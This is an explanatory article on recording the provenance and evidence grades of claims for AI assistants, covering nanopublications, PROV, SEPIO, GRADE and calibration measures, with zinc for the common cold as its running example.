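# Attaching Provenance and Evidence Grades to Claims for AI Assistants

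## What are provenance, evidence grades and calibration?

A claim is a single statement that can be true or false, such as "zinc shortens the common cold". Provenance is the record of a claim's source, its author and the steps that produced it. An evidence grade is a rating, on a fixed scale, of how strongly a body of research supports the claim. Calibration is how closely the confidence stated by a person or system matches how often they are right. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster says "90% sure", they are right about nine times in ten. All three matter to AI assistants, which compose answers as text and have to convey how far a reader should trust each one.

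*Zinc for the prevention and treatment of the common cold* (2024), a systematic review of medical trials published by Cochrane, concluded that zinc taken during a cold may shorten it by about two days, though the reviewers had little confidence in that result. It also found that zinc probably causes more minor side effects, and that taking it beforehand may do little or nothing to prevent a cold. An assistant that replies "zinc shortens the common cold" keeps the direction of one finding but omits the "may", the weakness of the evidence, the side effects and the difference between treating and preventing, and it cites no source the reader could check.

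Assistants do drop this kind of detail. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 chatbot summaries of papers in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. Some chatbots were nearly five times more likely than human summarisers to overgeneralise, according to *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, a Scimex news release on the study. Asking for accuracy made the overgeneralising worse. The chatbots tested are old by now, but scientists have a similar habit. They often write what Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, call generics, which are unquantified statements about a whole category, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". The zinc claim has the same form, since it gives no dose, patient group or effect size.

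Losing a claim's source causes a different problem, because readers may not learn that the source has been withdrawn. In 2014 the medical journal JAMA published a summary of the evidence on zinc that drew on an earlier Cochrane review. Cochrane withdrew the review in April 2015, after the researcher Harri Hemilä reported errors in it and alleged plagiarism. JAMA's summary stood until its authors retracted it in December 2016, according to Retraction Watch's *JAMA article on zinc for the common cold retracted* (2016). For those twenty months, anyone who had copied the summary's conclusion without a link to the review had no easy way to discover that the review had been withdrawn.

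### Truth, evidence, source and confidence

"Certainty" can refer to whether a claim is true, how strong the evidence for it is, how reliable its source is, or how confident a model is in its answer. These usually go together, so they are easy to confuse, but any two can diverge.

Good evidence can support a claim that turns out to be false. In 2001, a randomised trial in Leuven, Belgium, tested tight blood-sugar control in surgical intensive care. Deaths in hospital fell from 10.9% to 7.2%, according to Wiki Journal Club, and critical care organisations pushed for early adoption in both surgical and medical units, according to NEJM Journal Watch. *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients* (2009) then reported a trial of 6,104 patients, in which 27.5% of those under tight control died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% of the others. The effect did not differ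 significantly between surgical and medical patients, so the mix of patients does not readily explain the reversal.

Nor is this an isolated case. Beta-blockers were a cornerstone of treatment after a heart attack for decades. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (2025) pooled five trials with 17,801 patients whose hearts still pumped normally, and the drugs made no significant difference: 8.1% of treated patients died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure, against 8.3% of the untreated. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, counted 396 such reversals among 3,017 randomised trials. Leaving out the trials of new practices, that is about a quarter of the trials that tested an established one. (It does not follow that a quarter of medicine is wrong,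 since researchers are likelier to test a practice they already doubt.)

An unreliable source can also be right. *Zinc for the Common Cold* (Singh and Das), a review that was later withdrawn, reported that lozenges significantly shorten colds at doses of 75 mg a day or more. The withdrawal notice (Cochrane, 2016) concerns the calculation and possible copying of data. It does not establish that zinc fails to work, and the replacement review also weakly suggests that zinc shortens colds. A program that deleted every claim from a withdrawn paper would sometimes delete a true one, so it should instead stop counting the paper as evidence for those claims.

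The replacement review shows that a reliable source, here Cochrane, can report weak evidence. A label reading "source: Cochrane, highly trusted" would be accurate, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a rating of the evidence on zinc. Hemilä and Chalker dispute that the evidence is weak in *Shortcomings in the Cochrane review on zinc for the common cold (2024)*. They reanalysed largely the same trials, kept only those of lozenges in adults, and called the result "very strong evidence". Hemilä has published in favour of zinc lozenges for years, so he is not neutral, but some of the objections are substantial. One is that the Cochrane analysis pooled lozenges with nasal sprays, at doses that differed several thousandfold. An evidence grade is therefore someone's judgement, and it needs its own provenance.

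A model can state high confidence in answers that are often wrong. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five small open models on factual and mathematical questions and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. In 13,121 of 15,000 replies, the stated confidence was 90 or higher. Yet on the 842 test questions where the researchers could compare all their measures of confidence, the models answered correctly only 28% of the time.

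Weak evidence does not reliably lower a model's confidence either. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) replaced the correct option in medical multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. The models stayed highly confident and failed to abstain. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) presented models with pairs of conflicting statements. Every model preferred a statement with a named source to one without, even when the source was only a social media user, and models favoured popular sources over less popular ones. This experiment measured which statement a model adopts rather than its confidence, but it shows that a source label can sway a model for reasons other than reliability.

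### Where a model's answer comes from

A language model learns by predicting text, and the facts it learns are spread across billions of numerical parameters. When it answers from memory, it uses those parameters to compute a likely continuation of the question, without looking anything up. The training data are, in practice, "lost to citation" (Silvello, 2026, *Data Citation for Large Language Models*). Methods exist for estimating which training texts shaped an answer, but they require a lot of computation, are approximate, and don't produce anything like a reference.

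In free-text retrieval, the usual form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. The answer can then point to a document. But *ConflictScore* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how models handle contradictory documents, notes that retrieved material ranges from authoritative references to conspiracy websites. Unless someone labels the passages, the model has to infer the quality of each one from its wording and any details of origin that come with it.

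A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things. Each link is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (zinc, shortens, common cold). *When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system typically answers a question from a graph. The system identifies the things the question mentions, pulls out the part of the graph around them, and writes the resulting chains of triples into the model's input. Triples are precise, and a program can follow them from one fact to the next.

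They also include very little context. Silvello's example, (Aspirin, treats, Headache), doesn't show whether someone extracted the fact from a paper, an expert entered it by hand, or a program inferred it from other facts. Citing the whole graph also cites millions of unrelated assertions. The zinc triple is arguably worse than its source passage because it drops the word "may". A structured format helps with certainty only if it has a place to record it. Nanopublications, small machine-readable records that keep an assertion together with its provenance, are one attempt to provide such a place.

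### Measuring calibration

Confidence, for a model, is the probability that it states or implies for its own answer. Researchers can ask for a number, read a signal from the model's internal activity, or sample several answers and see how often they agree. Calibration is the match between that confidence and how often the answers are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving bigger bins more weight:

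$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. A lower value means better calibration.

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 0.9 confidence and ten at 0.6, and gets six of each ten right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the 0.9 bin and zero in the 0.6 bin. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

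If this model stated 0.6 every time, its ECE would drop to zero, because twelve of its twenty answers, or 60%, are right. But its stated confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check, because it would be the same for all of them. *JUCAL* (2026) observes more generally that a classifier that ignores its input can reach an ECE of zero.

What the repaired model lacks is discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A common measure of it is the AUC (area under the curve). As *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains, one pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts how often the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects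 both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. Here are three models that each get the same twelve of twenty answers right:

| Confidence stated | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on ten answers (six right), 0.6 on ten (six right) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.285 |
| 0.6 on all twenty | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 0.8 on the twelve right, 0.4 on the eight wrong | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.088 |

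The model in the last row has the worst ECE but is the most useful, because a reader could discard every claim with a confidence below 0.5.

Real models show the same pattern. On their 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found that confidence stated in words had a better ECE (0.037) than agreement among sampled answers (0.070). But agreement was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong, and it had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence looked well calibrated because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a starker case in a small model that answers questions about images. Its stated and internal confidence looked equally well calibrated, but stated confidence scored 0.49 at detecting errors, no better than chance, while internal confidence scored 0.92.

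ECE also depends on the number of bins, a weakness that *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, the internal signal had an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten on the same answers, so small differences in ECE between two systems deserve little weight.

Evidence grades can be put through the same two tests by checking whether a result held up when new studies arrived, instead of whether an answer was right. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) applied both tests to 160 bodies of medical evidence. Experts expected at least 86% of results with the top grade to stay stable, and 71–76% did. They expected at most a third of results with the lowest grade to stay stable, and 54% did by the strictest definition. Discrimination,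 on a statistic equivalent to AUC, was 0.56 to 0.58. A later study of 150 Cochrane reviews, *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024), reported a better result for the top grade, with 27 of 29 results keeping their direction and statistical significance after an update. The lower grades were hard to tell apart, as 76% of moderate, 65% of low and 75% of very low results did the same. Both samples of top-graded evidence are small, and a stable result can still be wrong, but a model that turned grades into percentages the way experts do would probably be miscalibrated.

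### The question

Does giving a model graded, sourced claims make what it says about certainty more accurate than giving it passages of text?

Structured claims with evidence grades could plausibly help a model, because a grade condenses the work of people who have read all the trials, whereas a model with five retrieved passages has to infer the state of the evidence from a sample. But good passages already contain much of this information. For example, the abstract of the 2024 zinc review includes "low-certainty evidence" right beside the two-day estimate, so a model given the abstract also has the grade. Structured claims may therefore help mainly where the retrieved text omits the grade or contradicts itself.

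"Accurate about certainty" also has two meanings, because an assistant can judge how strong the evidence is or how likely the claim is to be true. It can be 95% confident that the evidence on zinc is weak and still have no firm view on whether zinc works. Researchers can score confidence directly, using ECE and AUC, only when the correct answer is known. Nobody knows whether zinc works, so they can only compare the assistant's rating of the evidence with the reviewers' grade. A fair test would ask one model the same questions with the same evidence, presented once as passages and once as graded claims, and measure both discrimination and calibration.

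## How are claims and their sources recorded for machines?

The first specification for nanopublications appeared in 2010. The idea was that scientists should publish their results as separate statements that a computer can interpret, as well as in articles. Each record contains an assertion, its provenance, and details of who published it and when, but the basic form can hold little of the evidence behind the claim. Several other schemes record some of this evidence.

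### Inside a nanopublication

Nanopublications use RDF (Resource Description Framework), a standard for writing facts as triples. A named graph gives a group of triples its own identifier so that other triples can describe the group as a whole, which is inconvenient with plain triples alone. A nanopublication contains three main named graphs (the assertion, the provenance and the publication information) and a short "head" that links them.

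Here is the zinc claim in simplified form. In a real record, most of these names would be web identifiers (URIs), so that every record using the identifier for zinc refers to the same substance.

```
head {
  this        hasAssertion         assertion
  this        hasProvenance        provenance
  this        hasPublicationInfo   pubinfo
}
assertion {
  zinc        shortens             common-cold
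}
provenance {
  assertion   wasDerivedFrom       cochrane-zinc-review-2024
  assertion   wasGeneratedBy       manual-extraction
  assertion   wasAttributedTo      cochrane-reviewers
}
pubinfo {
  this        created              2026-12-01
  this        creator              j-smith
  this        license              public-domain
  this        signedBy             j-smith
}
```

The word `this` stands for the record's own identifier. The three lines of the head name the record's parts, and the assertion is a single triple.

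The provenance lines use relations from PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's (W3C) general provenance standard. PROV distinguishes entities (such as documents and datasets), activities (processes that use or produce entities) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). `wasDerivedFrom` links the assertion to another entity, the review. `wasGeneratedBy` links it to an activity, here someone reading the review and extracting the claim. `wasAttributedTo` links it to the agents responsible for the finding.

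The last four lines give the record's own date, creator, licence and signer. J. Smith, an invented curator, is responsible for the record, and the Cochrane reviewers are responsible for the finding.

However, Smith has left out the reviewers' "may", so this record attributes to them an unqualified claim that they never made, and nothing in the format would reveal the error. Smith could add triples for the dose, the patients and the size of the effect, but the format has no standard place for the strength of the evidence. *Bridging the Scientific Knowledge Gap and Reproducibility* (Chhetri, Halchenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that the nanopublication vocabulary does not define a class for evidence. It relies on the provenance to show how someone arrived at the assertion.

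### Identifiers that reveal changes

Provenance is of little use if someone can edit it undetected. *Trusty URIs* (Kuhn and Dumontier, 2014) proposed including a cryptographic hash of a record's content in the record's identifier. A hash is a short string computed from data. The same data always give the same hash, and even a tiny change to the data gives a different one.

The record contains its own identifier, and the identifier depends on the record, so Kuhn and Dumontier use a placeholder. Their program puts a blank wherever the hash will go, sorts the triples into a fixed order, and computes the hash with the standard SHA-256 algorithm. It then writes the 43-character result into the blanks. To check a record, anyone can put the blanks back, recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the record. Because the program sorts the triples first, the check applies to the record's content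 and still works if someone saves the record in another format.

If someone changed `shortens` to `prevents` in the zinc record, the recomputed hash would no longer match the identifier. The check also covers any nanopublications the record cites by trusty URI, and those they cite in turn. But it doesn't cover ordinary links, so it can't show whether the Cochrane review has changed since Smith read it. An author can also alter a record and issue it under a new identifier, and others will notice only if someone had already linked to the old one.

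The network of servers that now stores nanopublications accepts only signed records, according to *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing* (2026). To retract a record, its publisher issues another nanopublication that refers to it, and the servers keep the old record but flag it as invalid. If someone had stored JAMA's 2014 conclusion about zinc with a link to the Cochrane review behind it, a program could have found that record as soon as Cochrane withdrew the review. Somebody would still have had to run the search and publish the retraction.

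A signature identifies the key used to sign a record, but anyone can create a key, so the servers compute a trust score for each account. The calculation starts with a total of 1.0, sets a tenth aside, and divides the rest among a founding group. Each account keeps a tenth of what it receives and passes the rest to the accounts it endorses. The live network has fourteen founding accounts. If each belonged to a different person, each would receive 0.9 ÷ 14, or about 0.064, and would keep about 0.006 of it. An attacker gains little by creating a thousand fake accounts and endorsing them all, because the fake accounts must split what the endorsing account passes on. The score helps determine how much an account may publish, but it does not measure the evidence for any claim.

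### What other schemes add

Giachelle, Marchesin and colleagues (2025) note in *Extending Nanopublications with Knowledge Provenance for Multi-Source Scientific Assertions* that PROV has no reliability scores and no way to mark evidence as supporting or contradicting an assertion. For example, PROV alone can show that an assertion came from twelve papers, but not that two of them disagree with it.

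Clark, Ciccarese and Goble (2013) objected in *Micropublications* that nanopublications model a statement without the data behind it. They cite an analysis of more than 300 papers on one neuromuscular disorder, which found that reviews in reputable journals had stated claims as facts when the chain of citations led to no evidence. Their alternative, the micropublication, treats a scientific paper as an argument and records disagreement. The smallest micropublication is a statement with its author, and a fuller one links the claim to data, the data to the methods that produced them, and background statements to the papers they come from.

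One example is a paper claiming that the drug rapamycin reverses an Alzheimer's-like disease in mice. Its support includes measurements on treated and untreated mice, the feeding protocol and memory test used to get them, and an earlier finding that these mice are a reasonable model of the human disease. Anyone who doubts the mouse model can challenge that finding, and so indirectly challenge the main claim. (Argumentation frameworks address how much such a challenge should weaken the claim.) The claim is recorded in ordinary language, which keeps words like "may". But a conventional program can't easily tell whether two differently worded claims mean the same thing, so curators have to group equivalent claims around a representative one. The approach is still used in *Symposium* (2026), a specification for the records of AI agents that do research, which builds on micropublications and their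 successor, the Evidence Graph Ontology.

The Evidence and Conclusion Ontology (ECO) is a standard vocabulary that biologists use to label types of evidence. It had 1,941 terms, ranging from "experimental evidence" to particular laboratory techniques, when Nadendla, Jackson and colleagues (2021) described it in *ECO*. Each type of evidence has one term for assertions a person made after reviewing the evidence and another for assertions a program made automatically. In Swiss-Prot, the expert-curated part of the protein database UniProt, 98.9% of proteins have annotations with ECO terms. But a term doesn't show how strong the evidence is, so a careful experiment and a sloppy one of the same type get the same label.

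SEPIO, the Scientific Evidence and Provenance Information Ontology, comes closest to storing an evidence grade. It originally described evidence linking genes to traits, but its core model can now represent any kind of assertion, according to the *SEPIO Modeling Framework* from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which sets standards for genetic data. The model separates a proposition from somebody's assessment of it. An assessment rests on one or more evidence lines, each a set of findings that together make one argument for or against the proposition. GA4GH's *Evidence Line* gives each line a direction (supports, disputes or neutral) and, optionally, a strength and a numerical score.

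ClinGen, which classifies genes and genetic variants by their role in disease, uses this model for all its classifications, according to *Generating Clinical-Grade Gene–Disease Validity Classifications Through the ClinGen Data Platforms*. A sample record in ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile* classifies a variant as "pathogenic", with the direction "supports", the strength "definitive" and a score of 16.

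The dispute over zinc would also fit. The proposition that zinc shortens colds would have two assessments, a low strength from the Cochrane reviewers and a very high one from Hemilä and Chalker. Entering their analyses as two evidence lines for the same assessment would be a mistake. Evidence lines are supposed to be independent arguments, according to the definition on Ontobee, a directory of ontologies, but these two analyses draw on largely the same trials.

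Wikidata, the free database that anyone can edit, takes a simpler approach. Editors attach references to a statement, usually with "stated in" for a publication or "reference URL" for a web page (*Help:Sources*). Wikidata can hold conflicting values, and editors can rank them as preferred, normal (the default, according to *Help:Ranking*) or deprecated. These ranks are not evidence grades. When Wikimedia Deutschland announced them, it described preferred statements partly as the most current ones, so a city's latest population estimate can outrank an older but more careful count.

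| Scheme | Source | Type of evidence | Disagreement | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic nanopublication | Yes | Only with borrowed terms, such as ECO's | No | No |
| PROV | Yes | No | No | No |
| Micropublication | Yes | Yes, as data and methods | Yes | Only in the claim's wording |
| ECO | No | Yes | No | No |
| SEPIO | Yes | Yes, as evidence items | Yes | Yes |
| Wikidata | Yes | No | Yes, as rival values | No |

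Designers can combine these schemes, and nanopublications often contain both PROV relations and ECO terms. However, Chhetri and colleagues surveyed 23 ontologies and found that the ones for provenance widely reuse PROV, while the ones for assertions and evidence have no comparable common model. A program therefore can't safely treat a "strength" from one database as equivalent to a "certainty degree" from another.

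### Claims with many sources

The basic nanopublication works well for a claim with one source, such as an entry in a curated database. *Provenance-Driven Nanopublications* (Menotti, Marchesin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where it works badly, in which ten papers support the claim that BRAF is an oncogene, a gene that can drive cancer, and two refute it. If each paper had its own nanopublication, none of the twelve would show the balance of the evidence, and a program that retrieved just one would find no sign of a dispute. A single record with twelve `wasDerivedFrom` links would not show which two papers disagree.

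A systematic review partly avoids this problem because it is a single source that combines many studies. That is why the zinc record above looks so tidy, though the record still has no place for Hemilä and Chalker's objections.

Menotti and her colleagues address this by adding a fourth part, called "knowledge provenance", alongside the assertion, the provenance and the publication information. It links the assertion to individual sentences from the literature through the relation `supportedBy` or `conflictingWith`. It can also hold the probability that the assertion is true, according to its creator, and a label of "reliable" or "unreliable" with the reason. The fourth part is optional, so existing nanopublications remain valid.

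The researchers tried this on claims from CORE, a system that extracts sentences about genes and cancers from research papers and combines them. For each pair of a gene and a cancer, CORE estimates how likely the gene is to be an oncogene, a tumour suppressor or a biomarker. It then checks that the sentences are informative enough and that the probability of the most likely role exceeds that of the next by more than 0.4. From the full collection of 231,099 claims, the researchers left out those with too little evidence and published the remaining 197,511 as extended nanopublications. Of these, 156,172 had passed both checks and 41,339 had contrasting evidence. If the researchers had published only the reliable claims, users of the collection could not have seen from it that the other 41,339 were in dispute.

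One record contains the claim that the gene ANP32A is a tumour suppressor in pancreatic cancer. In the basic format, its provenance is only a link to the database's website and a note that a program made the assertion. The extended version is far more useful because it lists three supporting sentences and one conflicting sentence, which a reader can check, and gives a probability of 0.75. The "conflicting" label is doubtful, however, because that sentence also reports that the gene inhibits the growth of pancreatic cancer cells. The record also lists sentences rather than studies, so several could come from the same paper, and it does not grade the studies behind them.

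Menotti and colleagues then had three language models estimate the probability that each of 45,649 reliable claims was true. They gave the models the claim, the number of sentences for and against it, and up to fifteen sentences from each side. The models are old by now, and their estimates often differed. For ANP32A, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini both gave 0.1, while Llama 3.1 405B gave at least 0.8. GPT-4o mini gave exactly 0.85 for 51% of the claims. When the researchers checked 200 claims by hand, they judged Llama's probabilities accurate 76% of the time, DeepSeek's 75%, and GPT-4o mini's 58%. So sorting the evidence into "for" and "against" did not by itself produce good estimates. The experiment doesn't show whether sorting helped, because the researchers never gave the models the same evidence as ordinary text.

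The researchers also combined the three estimates into a single "crowd" score by multiplying each model's probability by that model's accuracy and averaging the results. Even if all three models were certain, the score could not exceed 0.70. Yet the published data store it in a field defined as the probability that the claim is true, so a program that relied on that definition would treat unanimous certainty as a 70% probability. Structured records need to include the provenance of their numbers, including the formulas used to calculate them.

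### How widely people use nanopublications

Counts of nanopublications differ by a factor of more than a hundred, depending on the network. Nanopub Registry's *How many nanopublications have been published?* (2026) puts the current network at roughly 80,000 signed records in mid-2026. An older network, now only an archive, preserves about 11 million more, most of them unsigned. The current network is growing, and a Nanopub Registry server at the University of Vienna held 87,631 records in August 2026. Its infrastructure is small, with 21 services on about six servers in January, according to Nanodash's status page. The 197,511 gene-cancer records, which outnumber all those on the Vienna server, are available from their authors' website and a research archive.

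A few publishers account for most of the activity. In May 2026, one large server held records signed by 616 people, organisations and programs, according to *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure*. One bot had signed about 41% of the records that the researchers could attribute, and the top ten signers about 87%. Many records aren't scientific claims. For example, the Registry publishes its count of nanopublications as a nanopublication.

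Assistants make little use of any of this so far. Silvello wrote in July 2026 that nanopublications and graphs with PROV annotations exist but are not integrated into the pipelines that feed language models. Developers are working on integrating them. Knowledge Pixels, which builds nanopublication software, now offers a "Nanopub Agent Skill" for AI agents.

### Objections and replies

Critics have long argued that nanopublications are too much work to write. Clark and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that an earlier experiment, which asked authors to write structured summaries of their papers, had faltered because they had little incentive to take part and the tools were poor. The tools have since improved. Authors can now fill in templates, and *FAIRer knowledge with AI-friendly nanopublications at Biodiversity Data Journal* describes how the publisher Pensoft has built nanopublications into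 the workflow of one of its journals. *The Semantic Ladder* (2026) proposes formalising text in steps.

Incentives are harder to fix. A few signers dominate, which suggests that most researchers still don't write nanopublications. AI could remove much of the effort. A March 2026 nanopublication titled "LLM-KG assessment" (Knowledge Pixels' *KG-CRAFT*) describes in machine-readable form an AI paper and the methods it discusses. But automatic extraction introduces its own errors.

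A second objection is that a finding loses its context when it becomes a triple. Scientists nearly always qualify their claims, and qualifications are awkward to express in a formal language. When Clark and colleagues tried to write the claim that rapamycin can slow Alzheimer's disease in mice as a nanopublication, they needed several layers of statements about statements. One reply is to group records. Vogt and Mons (2025), in *The Grammar of FAIR*, describe "nested" nanopublications, which leave the assertion empty and point to several other statements. The dose, the patients and the size of an effect could then each have their own statement and stay connected.

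Another reply is to write claims as English sentences in a fixed style called AIDA (atomic, independent, declarative, absolute). This keeps more of the meaning, but "absolute" sentences deliberately leave out words such as "probably". That is reasonable if another field records the uncertainty, as in SEPIO. A basic nanopublication has no such field, so the objection still applies.

The third objection, thin coverage outside biology, is the hardest to answer. *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure* lists collections of language data and a directory of historical periods, and a newsletter from the developers, *Happy New Year! (and December news)*, points to a project that uses nanopublications to annotate objects in colonial collections. These examples show that the format can work in other fields, but not that anyone has recorded much knowledge from those fields. Biology had a head start because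 it already had large curated databases, such as DisGeNET for genes and diseases, which researchers could convert in bulk. An assistant answering a question about economics or history will rarely find a nanopublication to retrieve.

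## How is the strength of evidence graded?

A database can reserve a field for the strength of a claim, as SEPIO does, but someone still has to decide what goes in it. In medicine, reviewers usually decide with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). An informal group of researchers began developing it in 2000, partly because the many competing scales confused people. More than 120 organisations now use or endorse it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*

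### How GRADE works

A GRADE rating is high, moderate, low or very low, and it applies to the evidence on a single outcome, not to a study or a review as a whole. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of compression stockings on long flights. The certainty is high that stockings prevent symptomless clots in the deep veins, moderate for clots in surface veins, and low for swelling. These ratings differ even though the results come from overlapping sets of trials. The rating for swelling dropped two levels because the trials used an unvalidated measure and did not hide who had worn the stockings.

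A rater starts from the design of the studies. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, because chance decides who gets the treatment. Evidence from observational studies starts at low, because people who take a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their health. Some raters use a detailed checklist called ROBINS-I and start observational studies at high, but normally take off two levels for the lack of randomisation, which brings the grade down to low.

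The low starting point looks increasingly sensible. The GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) describes an estimate that about 11,577 more papers using nine popular health datasets were published in 2025 than expected from earlier trends. Many had formulaic titles, which may be a sign that AI helped write the papers.

The rater then looks for five kinds of problem. Each usually lowers the rating by one level, or by two if it is very serious.

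Risk of bias covers flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as letting participants know which treatment they were getting. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) advise lowering the rating when flawed studies carry most of the weight in the pooled result. If sound studies carry enough weight and disagree with the flawed ones, reviewers should use only the sound ones and not lower the rating for risk of bias. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs appeared to shorten hospital stays by 4.41 days in the flawed trials and 1.00 day in the sound ones, and the reviewers based their conclusion on the sound trials.

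Inconsistency means the studies disagree and nobody can explain why. If a treatment works better in sicker patients, reviewers can instead report results for sicker and less sick patients separately. Indirectness means the studies answered a somewhat different question, for example by testing mostly people with diabetes when the question concerns everyone with heart disease. Imprecision means there are too few data to estimate the effect precisely.

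Publication bias occurs when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Guyatt and Wang's paper cites 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published as positive.

Three things can raise a rating, mostly for observational studies. The first is a large effect. The odds of sudden infant death are about 4.5 times as high for babies who sleep on their fronts as for babies who sleep on their backs. Confounding is unlikely to explain so big a difference, so the evidence gains a level. The second is a dose-response gradient, in which more of the treatment brings more of the effect. But a gradient can also come from confounding. Several studies found one between coffee and pancreatic cancer because heavier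 smokers drank more coffee, and smoking was the real cause. The third is a likely bias that works against the finding. If the sickest patients received a treatment and still did better than everyone else, the true benefit is probably larger than the measured one.

### What has changed in GRADE

Since 2017, the GRADE Working Group has defined certainty of evidence in terms of a threshold or range that raters choose. A rating expresses how sure they are that the real effect is above (or below) the threshold, or inside the range. This is more precise than the common description of certainty as confidence that an estimate is close to the true effect. *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, 2025) kept this definition but dropped a confusing set of categories for the thresholds. Raters now just state which threshold they used.

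The choice can change the grade. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses another result on corticosteroids for pneumonia, 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies, ran from 6 to 52 fewer. Every value in that interval is a benefit, so the claim "corticosteroids prevent some deaths" keeps its rating. The claim "corticosteroids prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000" loses a level for imprecision because the interval includes smaller effects. With a threshold of 5 deaths, the claim would keep its rating.

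Both papers led by Guyatt belong to Core GRADE, a simplified version that some GRADE methodologists published in 2025 without the Working Group's formal endorsement. It keeps all five reasons for lowering a rating but only two for raising one. It leaves out bias that works against the finding, which the Working Group's requirements still include. The online GRADE Book is replacing the Working Group's official manual, the *GRADE Handbook*. The new book makes major changes based on decision thresholds, according to Cochrane (2025).

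A machine-readable record therefore needs to include the outcome, the threshold and the version of GRADE along with a grade such as "low". Without them, a program may compare two grades that measure different things.

### Rating the evidence on zinc

The 2024 zinc review by Cochrane graded each outcome separately. Here are five of them:

| Outcome | Estimate (95% confidence interval) | Studies (people) | Certainty |
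|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a cold treated with zinc | 2.37 days shorter (0.53 to 4.21 shorter) | 8 (972) | Low |
| Still ill at the end of follow-up, when treated with zinc | Risk 48% lower (79% lower to 27% higher) | 5 (357) | Very low |
| Minor side effects of treatment | Risk 34% higher (15% to 55% higher) | 16 (2,084) | Moderate |
| Catching a cold while taking zinc | Risk 7% lower (15% lower to 1% higher) | 9 (1,449) | Low |
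| Length of a cold caught while taking zinc | 0.63 days shorter (1.29 shorter to 0.04 longer) | 3 (740) | Moderate |

The evidence that zinc has side effects is stronger than the evidence that it shortens colds. A single grade for "zinc" would hide this.

The two-day result comes from randomised trials, so it started at high and lost two levels. The review's abstract and plain-language summary describe the general weaknesses of the evidence but don't give a reason for each lost level. Some trials did not properly report how they assigned people to groups, which is a risk of bias. The trials also differed widely in how they gave zinc and how they tested it, which suggests inconsistency. Losing one level for each problem would account for the rating. *Zinc Supplementation Reduces Common Cold Duration among Healthy Adults* (2020), an earlier review of six lozenge trials, estimated a similar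 reduction of 2.25 days and also rated the evidence low, giving exactly those two reasons.

The case for inconsistency looks strong. The usual measure is I², the percentage of the variation between trials that reflects real differences rather than chance, and here it was 97%. Hemilä and Chalker argue, in effect, that this variation can be explained. *Shortcomings in the Cochrane review on zinc for the common cold (2024)* criticises mixing lozenges with nasal sprays and measuring the effect in days, because a one-day cold cannot get 2.37 days shorter. A percentage reduction would fit short and long colds better. Their point about the scale is reasonable, but separating out the lozenges does not remove all the inconsistency, since the 2020 review pooled only lozenges and still had an I² of 83%.

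Imprecision depends on the threshold. If the claim is that zinc shortens colds at all, the interval supports it, and the 972 participants exceed the 800 that *Core GRADE 2* treats as enough for an outcome of this kind. If the claim is that zinc shortens colds by at least a day, the interval includes smaller effects, so a strict rater could take off a third level and reach "very low". (Another rater might object that this counts the same problem twice, since disagreement between trials also widens the interval.)

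Publication bias is harder to judge. Most of the 34 studies in the full review either had industry-linked funding or did not report their funding, and small industry-funded trials are a warning sign. Statistical tests for missing studies need at least ten trials, and this result comes from eight. Indirectness is the least worrying of the five, because the trials gave zinc to people with colds and measured how long the colds lasted.

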